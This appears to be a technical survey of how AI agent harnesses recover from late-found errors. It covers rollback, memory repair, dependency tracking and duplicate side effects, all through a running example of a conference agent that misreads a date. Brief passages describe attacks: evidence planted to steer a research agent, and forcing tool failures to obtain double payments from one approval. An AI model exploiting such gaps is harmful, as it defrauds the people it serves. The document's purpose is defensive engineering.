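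Retro repaired six of ten test attacks without help. Two others needed the user to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and the remaining two needed the user to redo some work by hand. The logging slowed a conference paper-submission site by 35% and used 4 GB of storage a day. Workloads that constantly recompiled software ran 89% to 127% slower.

Retro relies on someone finding the original intrusion. A year later, *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*, by Chandra, Kim and colleagues, introduced Warp, a system that removed that requirement. An administrator applies a security fix retroactively, and Warp reruns the past requests that used the faulty code. If a request now gives a different result, it may have been an attack, and Warp repairs whatever depended on it. Warp recovered a wiki from six attacks, and the recording it needs reduced the site's throughput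 by 24% to 27%.

For the conference, someone could likewise change the brief to "4 March" and rerun every step that used the date, without first finding that the error entered at step 8. When the fault itself is known, this avoids relying on inaccurate fault location. But Warp reduces unrelated differences by recording the results of unpredictable functions and reusing them. An agent's model can give a different answer each time, and reusing its old answer would bring back the mistake.

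### Tracking dependencies between an agent's steps

An agent's steps are also harder to separate than the programs on a computer. The model reads its whole context at every step, and from step 8 that context contains "3 April", so a strict record would mark everything after step 8 as dependent on the date, including the speaker list.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *REVISE*, avoid this by dividing the work into a graph of smaller tasks, each of which reads named fields from a shared state. REVISE handles changes that a user makes while the work is under way:

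1. As each task runs, the software records which fields it reads and which earlier tasks it builds on.
2. When the user changes a field, REVISE finds the tasks that read it and everything that followed from them.
3. It stops affected tasks that are running, holds back those that have not started, and redoes finished ones.
4. It keeps unaffected work but checks it again before releasing any result, in case another change has arrived.

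If the records are too coarse to show what is safe, REVISE redoes everything after the earliest conflict. If it cannot find a safe starting point, it restarts the whole job.

With the model Qwen3-14B, REVISE made 56.0% fewer model calls than a full restart on one set of workflows and 40.6% fewer on another. Compared with redoing everything after the earliest conflict, it made 43.6% and 31.3% fewer calls. All 15,939 test runs gave the same result as a full restart. The gains were smaller on real coding material, where REVISE redid 12.9% less work than redoing everything after the earliest conflict and took about the same time overall. Selective repair also helps only when workflows contain independent branches. Only six of 20 real revisions from coding sessions seemed to leave a separate branch intact, but the sample was chosen to find different kinds of revision, so the true share could be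 higher or lower.

REVISE also has the advantage that the user's change shows exactly which field is wrong. In recovery from a late error, someone first has to trace the venue's reply to the date field, even with complete dependency records. The next section covers *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), which tracks dependencies among an agent's memories in a similar way.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *DART* when it is safe to redo one part of a job and leave later parts in place. In their example, an agent uses three people's calendars to find a meeting time and sends the invitations, but the calendar data turns out to be out of date. The software could easily rerun the search, but the invitations would still give the old time, which may not suit anyone.

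DART allows a local rollback only if it can identify the part that failed and find a checkpoint belonging to that part. It also requires that no finished later work has used the output the rollback would remove, and that the rollback does not cross an action DART's rules treat as irreversible. If any condition fails, DART reruns the whole task.

In tests on navigation, form-based scheduling and diagnosis where finished work had to survive the recovery, restoring the state from the start of the failed part never worked. DART succeeded every time and typically repeated one or two actions, whereas a full rerun repeated 16 to 29. In a separate check of 47 recovery decisions, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, and an audit found no mistakes in either group.

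DART depends on people to specify in advance where each part of a job begins and ends and what it passes on. Yang and colleagues tested only failures that raised a visible signal, and they explicitly exclude silent errors. They describe their fallback, rerunning the whole task, as always safe, but an agent rerunning the conference task could pay a second deposit while the first booking still stands.

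### When one agent's rollback forces another's

An error can also reach other agents. Wang and colleagues note that a false assumption can stay in memory until another agent reuses it. If one agent rolls back to a point before it sent a message, any agent that has read the message is relying on something that never happened in the restored state. That agent must roll back too, which may undo messages it sent in the meantime. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the domino effect.

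Suppose a planning agent saves checkpoints at steps 0, 10 and 20 of a shared clock, and a writing agent saves at steps 0, 5 and 15. They take turns sending messages at steps 3, 7, 12, 17 and 22, and the planner sends the first. An error enters the planner's work at step 21.

| Agent that goes back | Checkpoint restored | Latest exchange this breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 20 | Its message at step 22 |
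| Writer | 15 | Its message at step 17 |
| Planner | 10 | Its message at step 12 |
| Writer | 5 | Its message at step 7 |
| Planner | 0 | Its message at step 3 |
| Writer | 0 | None |

One mistake at step 21 has made both agents lose all their work. If both had saved at step 20 with no message in transit, they could have returned to that point together. The classical remedy is to coordinate checkpoints in this way.

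Dependency tracking can limit the damage further. If the planner sends the same message after its work is corrected, the writer has nothing to redo, just as Alice's login needed no repair. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich) extended Retro to track dependencies across several machines, though only as an early prototype. A language model will often word a rewritten message differently even if the meaning is the same, so a harness could compare only the facts that the receiver used, such as a date or a price.

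### What the conference agent can keep

After step 8, some of the conference agent's work depends on the date and some does not:

| Work after step 8 | Depends on the date? | What recovery can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the abstracts | No | Keep it |
| Drafting the speaker list | Apparently not | Keep it after a quick check |
| Memory note, step 10 | Yes | Replace the date |
| Spreadsheet entry, step 12 | Yes | Replace that cell only |
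| Choosing the hotel | Yes, because it needed rooms on 3 April | Search again for 4 March |
| Booking and deposit, steps 20 and 24 | Yes | Keep a record of both and deal with the hotel |
| Email, step 30 | The date does, the list of recipients does not | Reuse the recipients for a correction |
| Venue's reply, step 45 | No | Keep it as evidence for 4 March |

Returning everything to step 7 would discard even the reply that exposed the error.

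The speaker list is the uncertain case. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* warns that work can have dependencies missing from the execution plan. Suppose one author wrote that she would be abroad in April, so the agent left her off the list. The list contains no date, so a search for "3 April" would not flag it. *CohortFlow* (2026), which describes an agent that selects patients for medical studies, argues that when the meaning of a task changes, earlier work has to be checked against the new meaning as well as its place in the record. For the conference, that means rereading the authors' replies with 4 March in mind and adding anyone the agent wrongly left out, which should take much less work than redrafting the list.

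## Repairing the agent's context and memory

Correcting the spreadsheet and rechecking the speaker list does not change the text the agent reads. At step 45, its context still contains the misreading from step 8 and everything it wrote based on it, and its persistent memory still contains the note from step 10. Unless someone repairs both, the agent will keep using the wrong date, 3 April.

### How one wrong statement spreads

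The conference agent rereads "3 April" in its context at every step between the misreading and the venue's reply. At first the date is one reading of an ambiguous brief. By step 30 the context also holds the agent's own note, the spreadsheet entry, the hotel's confirmation and the email to attendees, all with the date 3 April. None is independent evidence, but they outnumber the single "03/04" in the brief, and the agent treats the date as settled in later steps.

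When a context gets too long, many harnesses replace its older part with a summary, which can remove any remaining sign that the agent was unsure. "The brief has 03/04, which I take to mean 3 April" can become "Date: 3 April", and a reader of the summary can't tell that the agent guessed. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can score well on tests of recall while losing the exact date, identifier or source that a later action needs. Persistent memory has the same weakness, and the problem lasts longer because the bare date carries over into sessions where the brief is no longer in the context.

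### What earlier errors do to later steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured the effect of past errors with a very simple task. Each model had a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 five-letter words. At each turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but their accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

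To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models stayed nearly perfect. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate every model became, and larger models were no better protected. They call this self-conditioning, and argue that training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has begun, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

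Self-conditioning disappeared in models trained to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most agents now run on such models, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than it was in 2025.

But the stable scores don't show that these models corrected anything. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as accurate if the model correctly adds the new number to the total it last reported, even if that total was wrong. Once its total is wrong, a model can score perfectly on every later turn and still carry the error to the end. The conference agent does something similar when it finds a suitable hotel, pays the correct deposit and writes to the right 200 people, all for the wrong day.

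The researchers also read a collection of annotated failures from more realistic tests. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They caution that it is often a matter of opinion whether a step in these tasks was correct.

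A false lead can also come from outside the agent. In *DEEPREWIND*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) planted evidence at the start of research tasks run by a GPT-4o agent. When the evidence supported a particular position, the agent adopted that position without independent support in 56% of runs. The figure was 62% when the evidence contradicted the position under study. The contradictory evidence also reduced the share of reference findings in the agent's reports on one benchmark from 16.2% to 13.5%. GPT-4o is an old model, so these rates are probably too high for current agents.

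### Four ways to repair the context

| Repair at step 45 | What the agent reads next | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Add a correction | The whole history, then "The date is 4 March" | Nothing, but every copy of 3 April stays |
| Cut back to step 7 | The brief and the work done before the misreading | The speaker list, the record of the booking, the venue's reply and the reason the path failed |
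| Restart from a checked summary | A short list of facts, each compared with its source | Any detail missing from the summary |
| Cut back to step 7 and keep a lesson | The early steps and a note on what went wrong | The later steps, apart from what the note records |

Adding a correction is the easiest repair and keeps all the good work. But the agent then has to apply it to every later statement that depends on the date, and agents often change their next action while keeping the mistaken belief. Asking the agent to recheck its own work is an unreliable substitute. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their running total at each turn, which helped one family of models at first but used up the context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

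Shortening the context worked better in the same experiments. Models that saw only the most recent turns stayed accurate for longer. This suits a running total, where each answer depends only on the one before, but a planning agent may still need a speaker's dietary requirement from step 3.

A summary can serve as a compromise if someone checks each line against an independent source, such as the date against the venue's reply. This takes the most effort of the four repairs and makes most sense when the context is already too long to keep.

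A clean cut removes every copy of the error from the context, along with the evidence that 3 April was wrong. A lesson written before the cut can preserve that evidence, but the model writing it has worked from the wrong date for 37 steps and may misidentify the mistake. If it records that the committee's brief was wrong, the restored agent may ask the committee to correct a brief that was right. If it records that the hotel was unsuitable, the agent may rule out a good hotel for 4 March.

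### Going back with a lesson

Three recent systems restore an earlier state but keep a note of the lesson learned. They differ in who decides to go back, how far back the agent goes, and what the note may contain.

GA-Rollback, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent*, gives the decision to a second model, called the assistant:

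1. After each action, the assistant reads the run so far and looks for mistakes. In household tasks it waits until the agent has taken six steps, so that it doesn't interrupt ordinary exploration.
2. If it finds a mistake, it names the earliest faulty action and explains the problem. The harness ignores the objection if the assistant's average confidence in its own words is below 0.93.
3. The harness resets the environment and replays the actions that came before the fault.
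4. The agent continues from there, with the explanation and a list of past mistakes in its context.

GA-Rollback raised Qwen2.5-14B's average success rate across three tests from 39.2% to 48.8%. Reflexion, an older method that restarts the whole task with notes from the previous attempt, scored 50.1%, and the two combined scored 53.8%. On WebShop, GA-Rollback used about six times as many tokens as an agent without it.

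GA-Rollback seems to help weaker models most. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* reports that it did better than an agent with no recovery mechanism when both used Qwen3-14B, but worse with two stronger models. With DeepSeek-V3, the average success rate was 47.7% with GA-Rollback and 62.9% without it. GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per task, so false alarms may explain part of the drop.

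GA-Rollback is also a poor fit for errors found late because it limits how far back one rollback can go, and an error older than the limit stays in the context. If the limit were 20 steps, a rollback from step 45 would take the conference agent back only to step 25, where it would still be planning for 3 April.

In AgentRewind, introduced earlier, Zhuang and colleagues leave the decision to the agent. To help it choose a checkpoint, the harness lists each one with a short description of what happened next. The agent's summary can include ideas that turned out to be false. The harness restores the files and context from its records without repeating any action, and adds the notes from all earlier rewinds.

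One AgentRewind case shows why the lesson from a failed attempt matters. An agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and build a catalogue of test files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay so. It repaired the library, then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting that overwrote all six files with valid images. An agent that continued from there recreated malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it passed nine of ten checks. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the files each time but lost its repairs, and after 26 attempts it passed eight checks. The agent with AgentRewind returned to just before it ran the program, kept the repairs, noted what the setting had done, and passed all ten.

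On the engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. It also raised success rates in two other harnesses, by 23.2 and 15.8 percentage points. Zhuang and colleagues then compared carrying on with using AgentRewind in 50 failed runs, continuing each run from the same state. Carrying on rescued 8% of the runs and AgentRewind rescued 30%, so most failed with either method. Restarting with notes was not reliably better than carrying on. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it succeeded in 70.8% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for carrying on and 83.1% for AgentRewind.

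*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* describes a third system, Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), which puts more control around each decision:

- **When to go back.** The agent can request a review, and the harness also schedules one every four to eight steps. A reviewing model decides whether to continue and rates the urgency u of the next review from 0 to 1. The next one follows after 4 + 4(1 − u) steps, so an urgency of 0.75 means five steps.
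- **Where to go.** A model first picks out the stretch of the run that probably contains the cause. It then compares the checkpoints in that stretch and chooses the latest one at which the cause is absent. For the conference, that would be the checkpoint after step 7.
- **What to keep.** The harness keeps four kinds of information outside the checkpoints: the task's goal, facts about how the environment works, a history of earlier attempts, and an analysis of the latest failure. It deliberately leaves out any description of the current state, because the restore makes such a description out of date.

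RIR had the highest average success rate with each of three models, beating the best rival method by 3.04 to 6.57 percentage points. It rolled back about once per task. It trailed in only one of nine comparisons, GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where it scored 50.7% and Reflexion scored 52.6%. The researchers attribute this to the limit of 24 steps per task, which left few steps to benefit from a rollback.

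Both teams switched off parts of their systems to see what each part contributed. The table gives success rates for GPT-5.4 on Zhuang and colleagues' engineering tasks and for DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments.

| What the system does after trouble | Engineering tasks | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Adds a lesson and restores nothing | Not tested | 70.5% |
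| Restores the context and adds a lesson, but leaves the files | 43.9% | Not tested |
| Restores the files and adds a lesson, but leaves the context | 65.9% | Not tested |
| Restores both without a lesson | 51.2% | 69.4% |
| Restores both and adds a lesson | 87.8% | 76.8% |

An incomplete repair can be worse than none. On the engineering tasks, an agent that was rolled back without a lesson from its failed attempt did worse than one that carried on, probably because it made the same choice again. The test's rules may have exaggerated the difference, since a run ended once the agent had failed the same check five times in a row. An agent whose context was restored without its files did even worse, which fits the earlier warning about mismatched layers.

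ScienceWorld's simulator responds to each action, so these agents, like those on the engineering tasks, had clearer signs of failure than the conference agent would get before step 45.

RIR treats whatever the agent observed in the discarded steps as history to recheck. This works in a simulator that the harness can fully restore, but restoring the conference agent to an earlier step doesn't cancel its hotel booking. A useful lesson for that agent would state that the committee writes the month first, so "03/04" means 4 March, and that the venue's reply confirms this. It would also record that the agent has booked and paid for a hotel on 3 April and emailed that date to 200 people.

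### Stored notes outlive the restored session

After a restore to step 7, the agent may still look up the note from step 10 and assume its own earlier work confirmed 3 April. The note can also mislead a different session that never saw the brief, such as one that orders the catering a week later.

Few systems can undo such a note. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 127 with updating it and only 27 with rollback. Fewer than 27 could help here, because that count combines three abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues call the survey a scoped map, not a complete census, but the gap is so large that a more thorough count would probably still find it.

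The first step is to keep old versions of each note, though an experiment in *MoM* (2026) shows that this is necessary but not sufficient. In each of 140 cases, the researchers told a memory system where an object was, then gave it a false update with a new location. Later they told it that the update was wrong, without repeating the original location. The system recovered the original location every time when it kept the old version and could return to it. It never did so with old versions switched off, because the original location was no longer stored anywhere.

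Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as a graph, kept the original location in every case but never restored it after the update was retracted. Graphiti marks the old fact as invalid when an update arrives, and it has no operation that makes an invalid fact valid again. It stored the retraction as another fact. A harness needs to keep the old version and have a way to reinstate it.

Restoring an earlier version of the memory can also discard too much. *ChronoMem* (2026) lets a user request an earlier memory state in plain language, but its history is linear, and a rollback deletes all later versions. For the conference agent, returning to the memory before step 10 would also delete any note recording the hotel's confirmation.

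MemTxn, a system from Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), keeps every version of each record in memory. Before each update, it saves a list of which versions are current. If the memory turns out to be damaged, it reinstates the whole list and marks the newer versions as rolled back. Reinstating the whole list matters because a single update can write to several records. In tests with faults that spanned several records, MemTxn restored the complete earlier state, whereas undoing one record left a mixture of old and new versions.

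MemTxn starts recovery only when something outside it reports a fault, and the date note does not look damaged. Once someone finds the mistake, restoring the list from before step 10 would also bring back older versions of every note the agent has changed since. The newer versions would still exist, so a person or the harness could restore the correct ones individually.

### Withdrawing what a bad note supported

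Correcting a note in an agent's memory isn't enough if the agent has drawn conclusions from it. Ding and colleagues point out that current systems usually treat a correction as a local edit, so the memory can contain both the corrected fact and old conclusions that depend on the wrong one.

Jon Doyle worked on this problem in 1979 with what he called truth maintenance. As *MemShift* (2026) summarises it, such a system withdraws a belief when the justifications for it fail, so it has to record why it holds each belief. It can keep a belief that still has another valid justification. In 1986 Johan de Kleer developed a variant that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions it rests on, so dropping an assumption immediately shows which beliefs lose their support.

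Suppose the committee's brief also gives "02/03" as the day registration closes, and the conference agent has saved five notes:

| Note | What it rests on | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The conference is on 3 April | "03/04" in the brief, read with the day first | Withdraw it and save 4 March, with the venue's reply as its source |
| Registration closes on 2 March | "02/03" in the brief, read with the day first | Withdraw it and save 3 February |
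| The caterer needs final numbers by 31 March | The conference date and the caterer's rule of three days' notice | Recalculate it as 1 March |
| The hotel has confirmed a booking for 3 April | The hotel's confirmation | Keep it, because the booking exists |
| One speaker needs step-free access | The speaker's email | Keep it |

Searching the notes for "3 April" would find the incorrect conference date, but also the booking note, which is true. It would miss the caterer's deadline and the registration date, which are also wrong. Following links from the conference date would find the caterer's deadline but not the registration date, which doesn't depend on the conference date. The conference and registration dates both depend on the same assumption about how the committee writes dates, and the agent can find both errors only if it has recorded that assumption.

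*MemShift* tags each derived value with the state of its sources, its writer, and the version of the definition used to derive it. According to the paper, three other memory formats record where a value came from but not the version of the definition. If the harness treated "dates have the day first" as such a definition, changing it would mark every date read under the old rule as outdated.

The links must also distinguish sources from consequences. The hotel's confirmation is a consequence of the agent's note, so the memory system should record it as one. If the system counts the confirmation as a second source for the conference date, the wrong date will remain in memory after the agent withdraws its reading of the brief.

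MemTX, a system with a confusingly similar name to MemTxn, automates this kind of withdrawal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *MemTX*. Each record carries its source, the dates for which it is valid, and links to the records it came from. When someone retracts a record, MemTX follows the links and treats each descendant according to its type:

- It revokes beliefs.
- It sets aside summaries and profiles so that the system can rebuild them from the sources that remain.
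- It logs actions as needing compensation if they are reversible, and otherwise records that an irreversible effect has escaped.

The researchers used a program to check the rules against 5.5 million possible states of a small memory, and found none in which an active record still depended on a revoked one. In tests on 90 purpose-built tasks, MemTX beat all eight alternatives with four of the five models and tied with the best alternative on the strongest model. It was also the only method with no harmful actions on any model. But the guarantee covers only recorded links, so MemTX never repairs a conclusion whose origin nobody recorded. This is a serious limitation because a language model can use anything in its context without declaring it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* also tracks dependencies and has the same weakness wherever a link is missing.

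Abaskohi and colleagues' DeepRewind applies truth maintenance within a single run of an agent that researches a question on the web and writes a report. It adds a control layer that keeps a graph of the agent's sources, claims, hypotheses, plans and draft passages, with links showing which supports which.

Before an agent commits to a claim, DeepRewind has a model estimate how much the commitment would narrow the remaining hypotheses, how much contrary evidence it would push aside, and how much work reversing it would take. DeepRewind averages the three estimates into an irreversibility score and multiplies the score by 1 − T, where T is the estimated chance that later research would expose a mistake. In one of its two modes, it blocks the commitment if the result is 0.35 or higher.

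Once a claim is committed, a monitor compares new evidence with it. If strong enough evidence contradicts the claim, DeepRewind withdraws it, marks the plans and draft passages that depended on it as stale or retracted, and keeps findings that have independent support. This step needs no further model calls and deletes nothing from the record.

With GPT-4o, later evidence overturned 31.7% of the original agent's commitments and 13.1% of those made under DeepRewind. Across four models and two benchmarks, DeepRewind raised the share of reference findings in the reports by 3.6 percentage points on average and increased running time by 14%. These figures combine the effects of blocking and withdrawal, so they don't show how well withdrawal alone works. Abaskohi and colleagues also acknowledge that the graph may lack links and that they did not test the model's estimates directly.

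The gate would probably miss the conference error. When the agent settles on 3 April at step 8, it discards the only alternative, so the narrowing score is at its maximum. But nothing has contradicted the date yet and almost no work depends on it, so the other two scores are near zero. If each score runs from 0 to 1, the average is about 0.33, just below the threshold even if T is zero. The monitor would be more useful, because the venue's reply is the kind of evidence that should trigger a withdrawal at step 45.

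### Checking a note before saving it

Catching a bad note at step 10 would avoid most of this work. MemTxn tries to do this by requiring each update to cite a passage from a source. The passage must appear in the source, and every word of the new value must occur in the passage in the same order. In a test with 60 genuine updates and 179 altered ones, MemTxn accepted all the genuine ones and rejected all the altered ones, while the next best method wrongly accepted 49. The altered updates contained inserted negations, reordered words or words substituted from elsewhere, which are exactly the mistakes the rule targets.

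In the conference example, MemTxn would reject a note that cited the brief and gave the date as "3 April" or "4 March", because neither month's name occurs in the brief's "03/04". It would accept only "03/04", which would be quite a good outcome because the next session could still see the ambiguity. But if the agent cited the hotel's confirmation instead, "3 April" would pass. Cui and colleagues state that their check does not establish whether a source is true.

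*Mnemosyne* (2026) applies a broader version of the same idea to whole workflows. It treats everything a model proposes as untrusted until it satisfies a set of executable rules, and it checks repairs the same way. In nine safety benchmarks it rejected the violations that the rules specified and admitted valid work, while reducing throughput by 5.2% to 6.6%. Its repairs changed nearly ten times fewer operations than recomputing everything. However, the checks catch only errors that the rules cover, so they would have caught the date error only if someone had written a rule about the order of day and month.

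Rules for settling conflicts can protect an error. In MemTX, when two records disagree, the one from the more authoritative source normally wins, and input from the user ranks near the top. If the note "3 April" inherits the authority of the committee's brief, MemTX could reject the venue's "4 March" because its source ranks lower. The brief never said 3 April, so the note should carry the lower authority of the agent's interpretation. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record evidence, recommends that each memory include when it was created, what evidence supported it, whether that evidence is still valid and whether later observations have replaced it. It would also help to record how much of a note like this one is the agent's own inference.

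### Rereading the source instead

An agent could also save fewer conclusions and go back to the original documents each time. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared rereading the current documents with keeping notes and repairing them after each change. Two small models used intensive care records to list patients' medications before and after someone withdrew or replaced a document.

Repairing only the affected notes used five to ten times fewer tokens than rebuilding all of them. But writing the notes took so many tokens that, over the whole task, every method with memory used at least twice as many as rereading. When Chu lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens overall than rereading everything after two to 14 uses, partly because the notes left things out. Rereading only the relevant documents used the fewest tokens at every length.

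None of the methods listed a withdrawn drug in 288 attempts, which is expected because the harness had removed the document and every note based on it. Replacing a value was harder for some methods. On one set of 13 patients, rereading picked up the new value every time, while two of the memory methods did so for eight or nine patients. In each miss, the model received notes containing the new value but left it out of its answer. This is weak evidence that rereading is more accurate, because the differences in overall success were not statistically significant and both models were small.

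Other memory systems do worse at removing withdrawn information. Chu cites tests by Shen and colleagues (2026) in which none of five systems enforced withdrawals in every case. Two could return the withdrawn record ranked above its replacement, although one did so only after the researchers overrode its default filter.

The agent can easily reread the short conference brief, but the date in it would still be ambiguous. The most useful thing to keep in memory is therefore that this committee writes the month first, which the brief doesn't mention, with the venue's reply attached as evidence.

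## Repeated actions after a restore

Returning the conference agent to step 7 erases its record of the hotel booking but leaves the reservation and the deposit in place. Booking a hotel is one of the agent's next tasks, so it will probably book one again.

If the agent receives the correct date with the restore, it books for 4 March, and the committee now has two reservations and has paid two deposits. If the agent misreads "03/04" again, it books the same rooms a second time for the same wrong night. A crash can also cause repeated actions, even without a semantic error, because a harness that restores the latest checkpoint repeats whatever the agent did after that checkpoint.

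A harness can prevent this with an effect log, a durable record of the side effects already released. It keeps the log outside the state it rolls back, so the entry for the hotel survives the return to step 7. The harness then has the harder task of deciding whether a new request repeats the old action or is a different one.

### Keys that assume an identical request

Web services have long used idempotency keys to guard against repeated requests. The client creates an identifier, sends it with the request, and reuses it if it has to send the request again. *Idempotent requests*, by the payment company Stripe, explains that Stripe saves its reply to the first request with a given key. If the same key arrives again, Stripe returns the saved reply and doesn't charge the card again. If the request's details have changed, it returns an error. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP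 Header Field*, propose a standard way to send such keys to any web service.

Keys work for ordinary programs because the program stores the request and its key, then sends the stored copy. A restored agent writes the request anew. As Wang and colleagues point out, a key derived from the original request may not match the new one. If the model makes up the key itself, it will almost certainly make up a different one. Suppose the conference agent does this when it books 40 rooms:

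| | Step 20 | After a restore, date misread again | After a restore, date corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night requested | 3 April | 3 April | 4 March |
| Key the agent makes up | hotel-4417 | conf-rooms-a92 | march-hotel-01 |
| What the hotel does | Makes a reservation | Makes another reservation | Makes another reservation |
| What the harness should do | Send the request | Return the first confirmation | Send the request and flag the reservation for 3 April |

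The harness could take over making the keys. If it calculates a key from the text of the request, the key changes whenever the agent words something differently, such as the name of the group. This method also merges two genuine orders if their text is identical. A better key stands for the intended action, such as "hotel for this conference", and the harness stores it where a rollback can't remove it. Stripe similarly suggests that shops can derive the key from the ID of the customer's shopping cart.

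With a key like that, a hotel that followed Stripe's rules would reject the corrected request, because it would reuse the old reservation's key with a different date. The restored agent could learn from the error that it had already booked a hotel. It would then need a new key for 4 March.

In the older version of its API, Stripe may delete an idempotency key after 24 hours, and it then carries out any request that reuses the key as a new one. An agent that discovers a mistake two days later can't count on the service to recognise the first request, so the harness needs its own record of the requests it has sent.

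### Replaying the result or forking the run

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 45 reported problems with the side effects of tool calls in 12 agent frameworks. Not all involve restores, but they include LangGraph running tools again when a run resumes, CrewAI sending emails twice and n8n repeating card charges when it retries. None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

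The researchers also tested this directly by running Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B on a simulated bank that recognised duplicate transfers by their reference numbers. The agent paid twice in all ten runs that they restored to a checkpoint from just before the transfer, and in none of the ten runs without a checkpoint. The sample is small and the model is not a strong one, but a stronger model would probably do no better, because a fresh reference number would still differ from the old one.

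A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. In two tests, the agent tried to reuse a single-use approval after a restore. Both attempts succeeded when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but the service rejected such attempts when it kept a list of used approvals.

ACRFence is the defence that Zheng and colleagues propose. It sits between the agent and its tools and follows a rule they call replay-or-fork:

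1. During normal work, it logs each irreversible call with its arguments and the branch of the run that made it.
2. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It disregards fields that change from run to run, such as reference numbers and timestamps, and compares the ones that express intent, such as the amount and the recipient.
3. If the new call means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded reply without running the tool. This is a replay.
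4. If the meaning differs, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier entry and requires it to declare a new branch before going on. This is a fork.
5. If the call relies on a spent approval, ACRFence tells the agent before it tries.

If the conference agent requested 3 April again, the request would lead to a replay, whereas a request for 4 March would lead to a fork. The replay would avoid a second deposit but wouldn't correct the date.

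The researchers had not built ACRFence when they described it, so their experiments demonstrate the problem but do not test the solution. The comparison in the second step is its weakest part, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call or be deliberately tricked. If the restored agent asks for 38 rooms where it had asked for 40, the new request could be a revised estimate of the same need or an additional order. ACRFence would presumably treat it as different and require a fork. If the agent declared one without reading the old entry, the committee would end up with 78 rooms.

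### Why the order of action and record doesn't help

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers more broadly what goes wrong when a restore works as designed. The researchers ran 347 tasks in each of five systems: LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes Agent, the coding agent Cline and the sandbox service E2B. In each of the 1,735 runs, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for five problems.

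| Problem after the restore | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint lacked internal state that the agent needed later | 67.2% |
| Parts of the checkpoint came from different moments | 28.2% |
| The outside world had changed, so that something the agent relied on no longer held | 11.4% |
| Repeating the later steps gave a different result that mattered to the task | 67.7% |
| An outside effect remained, but the restored agent had no record of it | 2.3% |

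Duplicate actions, such as booking the same hotel twice, were rare because most of the tasks involved local files and databases, with few payments or messages. The high figure for differing results depends on a broad definition, which counted a result as important if changing it could alter the outcome of the task.

Someone who can make a tool fail at the right moment can exploit these gaps without touching a checkpoint. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this on three of the frameworks and in one case obtained two payments from a single approval.

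Neither acting first nor recording first is safe if the harness fails between the two steps. If it acts first, the restored agent finds no record of the action and repeats it. If it records first, the restored agent skips an action that never happened. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and forced a failure between the action and the record each time. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. Ordinary crashes will seldom happen in that gap, so these figures don't predict how often a real agent would pay twice. They do mean that a harness needs help from the service, or a log that can represent an action whose outcome is still unknown.

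### Proving that a restore is safe

ACRFence relies on a model to judge each call. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces that judgement with an algorithm that either finds every safe way to continue or proves that there is none.

In their example, an agent has to buy one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase, and authorises a payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to compare a second supplier. A harness that looked only at the restored state could ask for the same approval again or let the agent pay both suppliers. The algorithm works from a record that the agent can't alter:

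1. It works out from the record what the agent has already done and which results the task still requires.
2. It lists every sequence of calls that would finish the task within the rules.
3. It removes any sequence that could, partway through, make a required result impossible to reach.
4. If no sequence remains, it rejects the request and returns a proof that others can check. Otherwise, the remaining sequences become the rules for what the agent may do next.

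Checking each plan separately would not be enough. Suppose a software team wants a workflow that keeps two ways of releasing a program possible. In a normal release, approval must come before deployment. In an emergency, the team deploys first and files a report afterwards. Each plan obeys the rules, but the harness can't keep both possible. If it allows deployment before approval, the normal release can no longer finish properly, and if it forbids that, the emergency release can't start. The algorithm therefore rejects the combination.

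The paper also proves that the harness can't always decide correctly unless its record shows which calls refer to the same action, even if it has kept every call and authorisation. Two histories can match in everything else and still require opposite answers. In the conference example, the log would have to link the restored agent's "book hotel" to the booking at step 20, because that link can't be inferred from the wording of the two requests.

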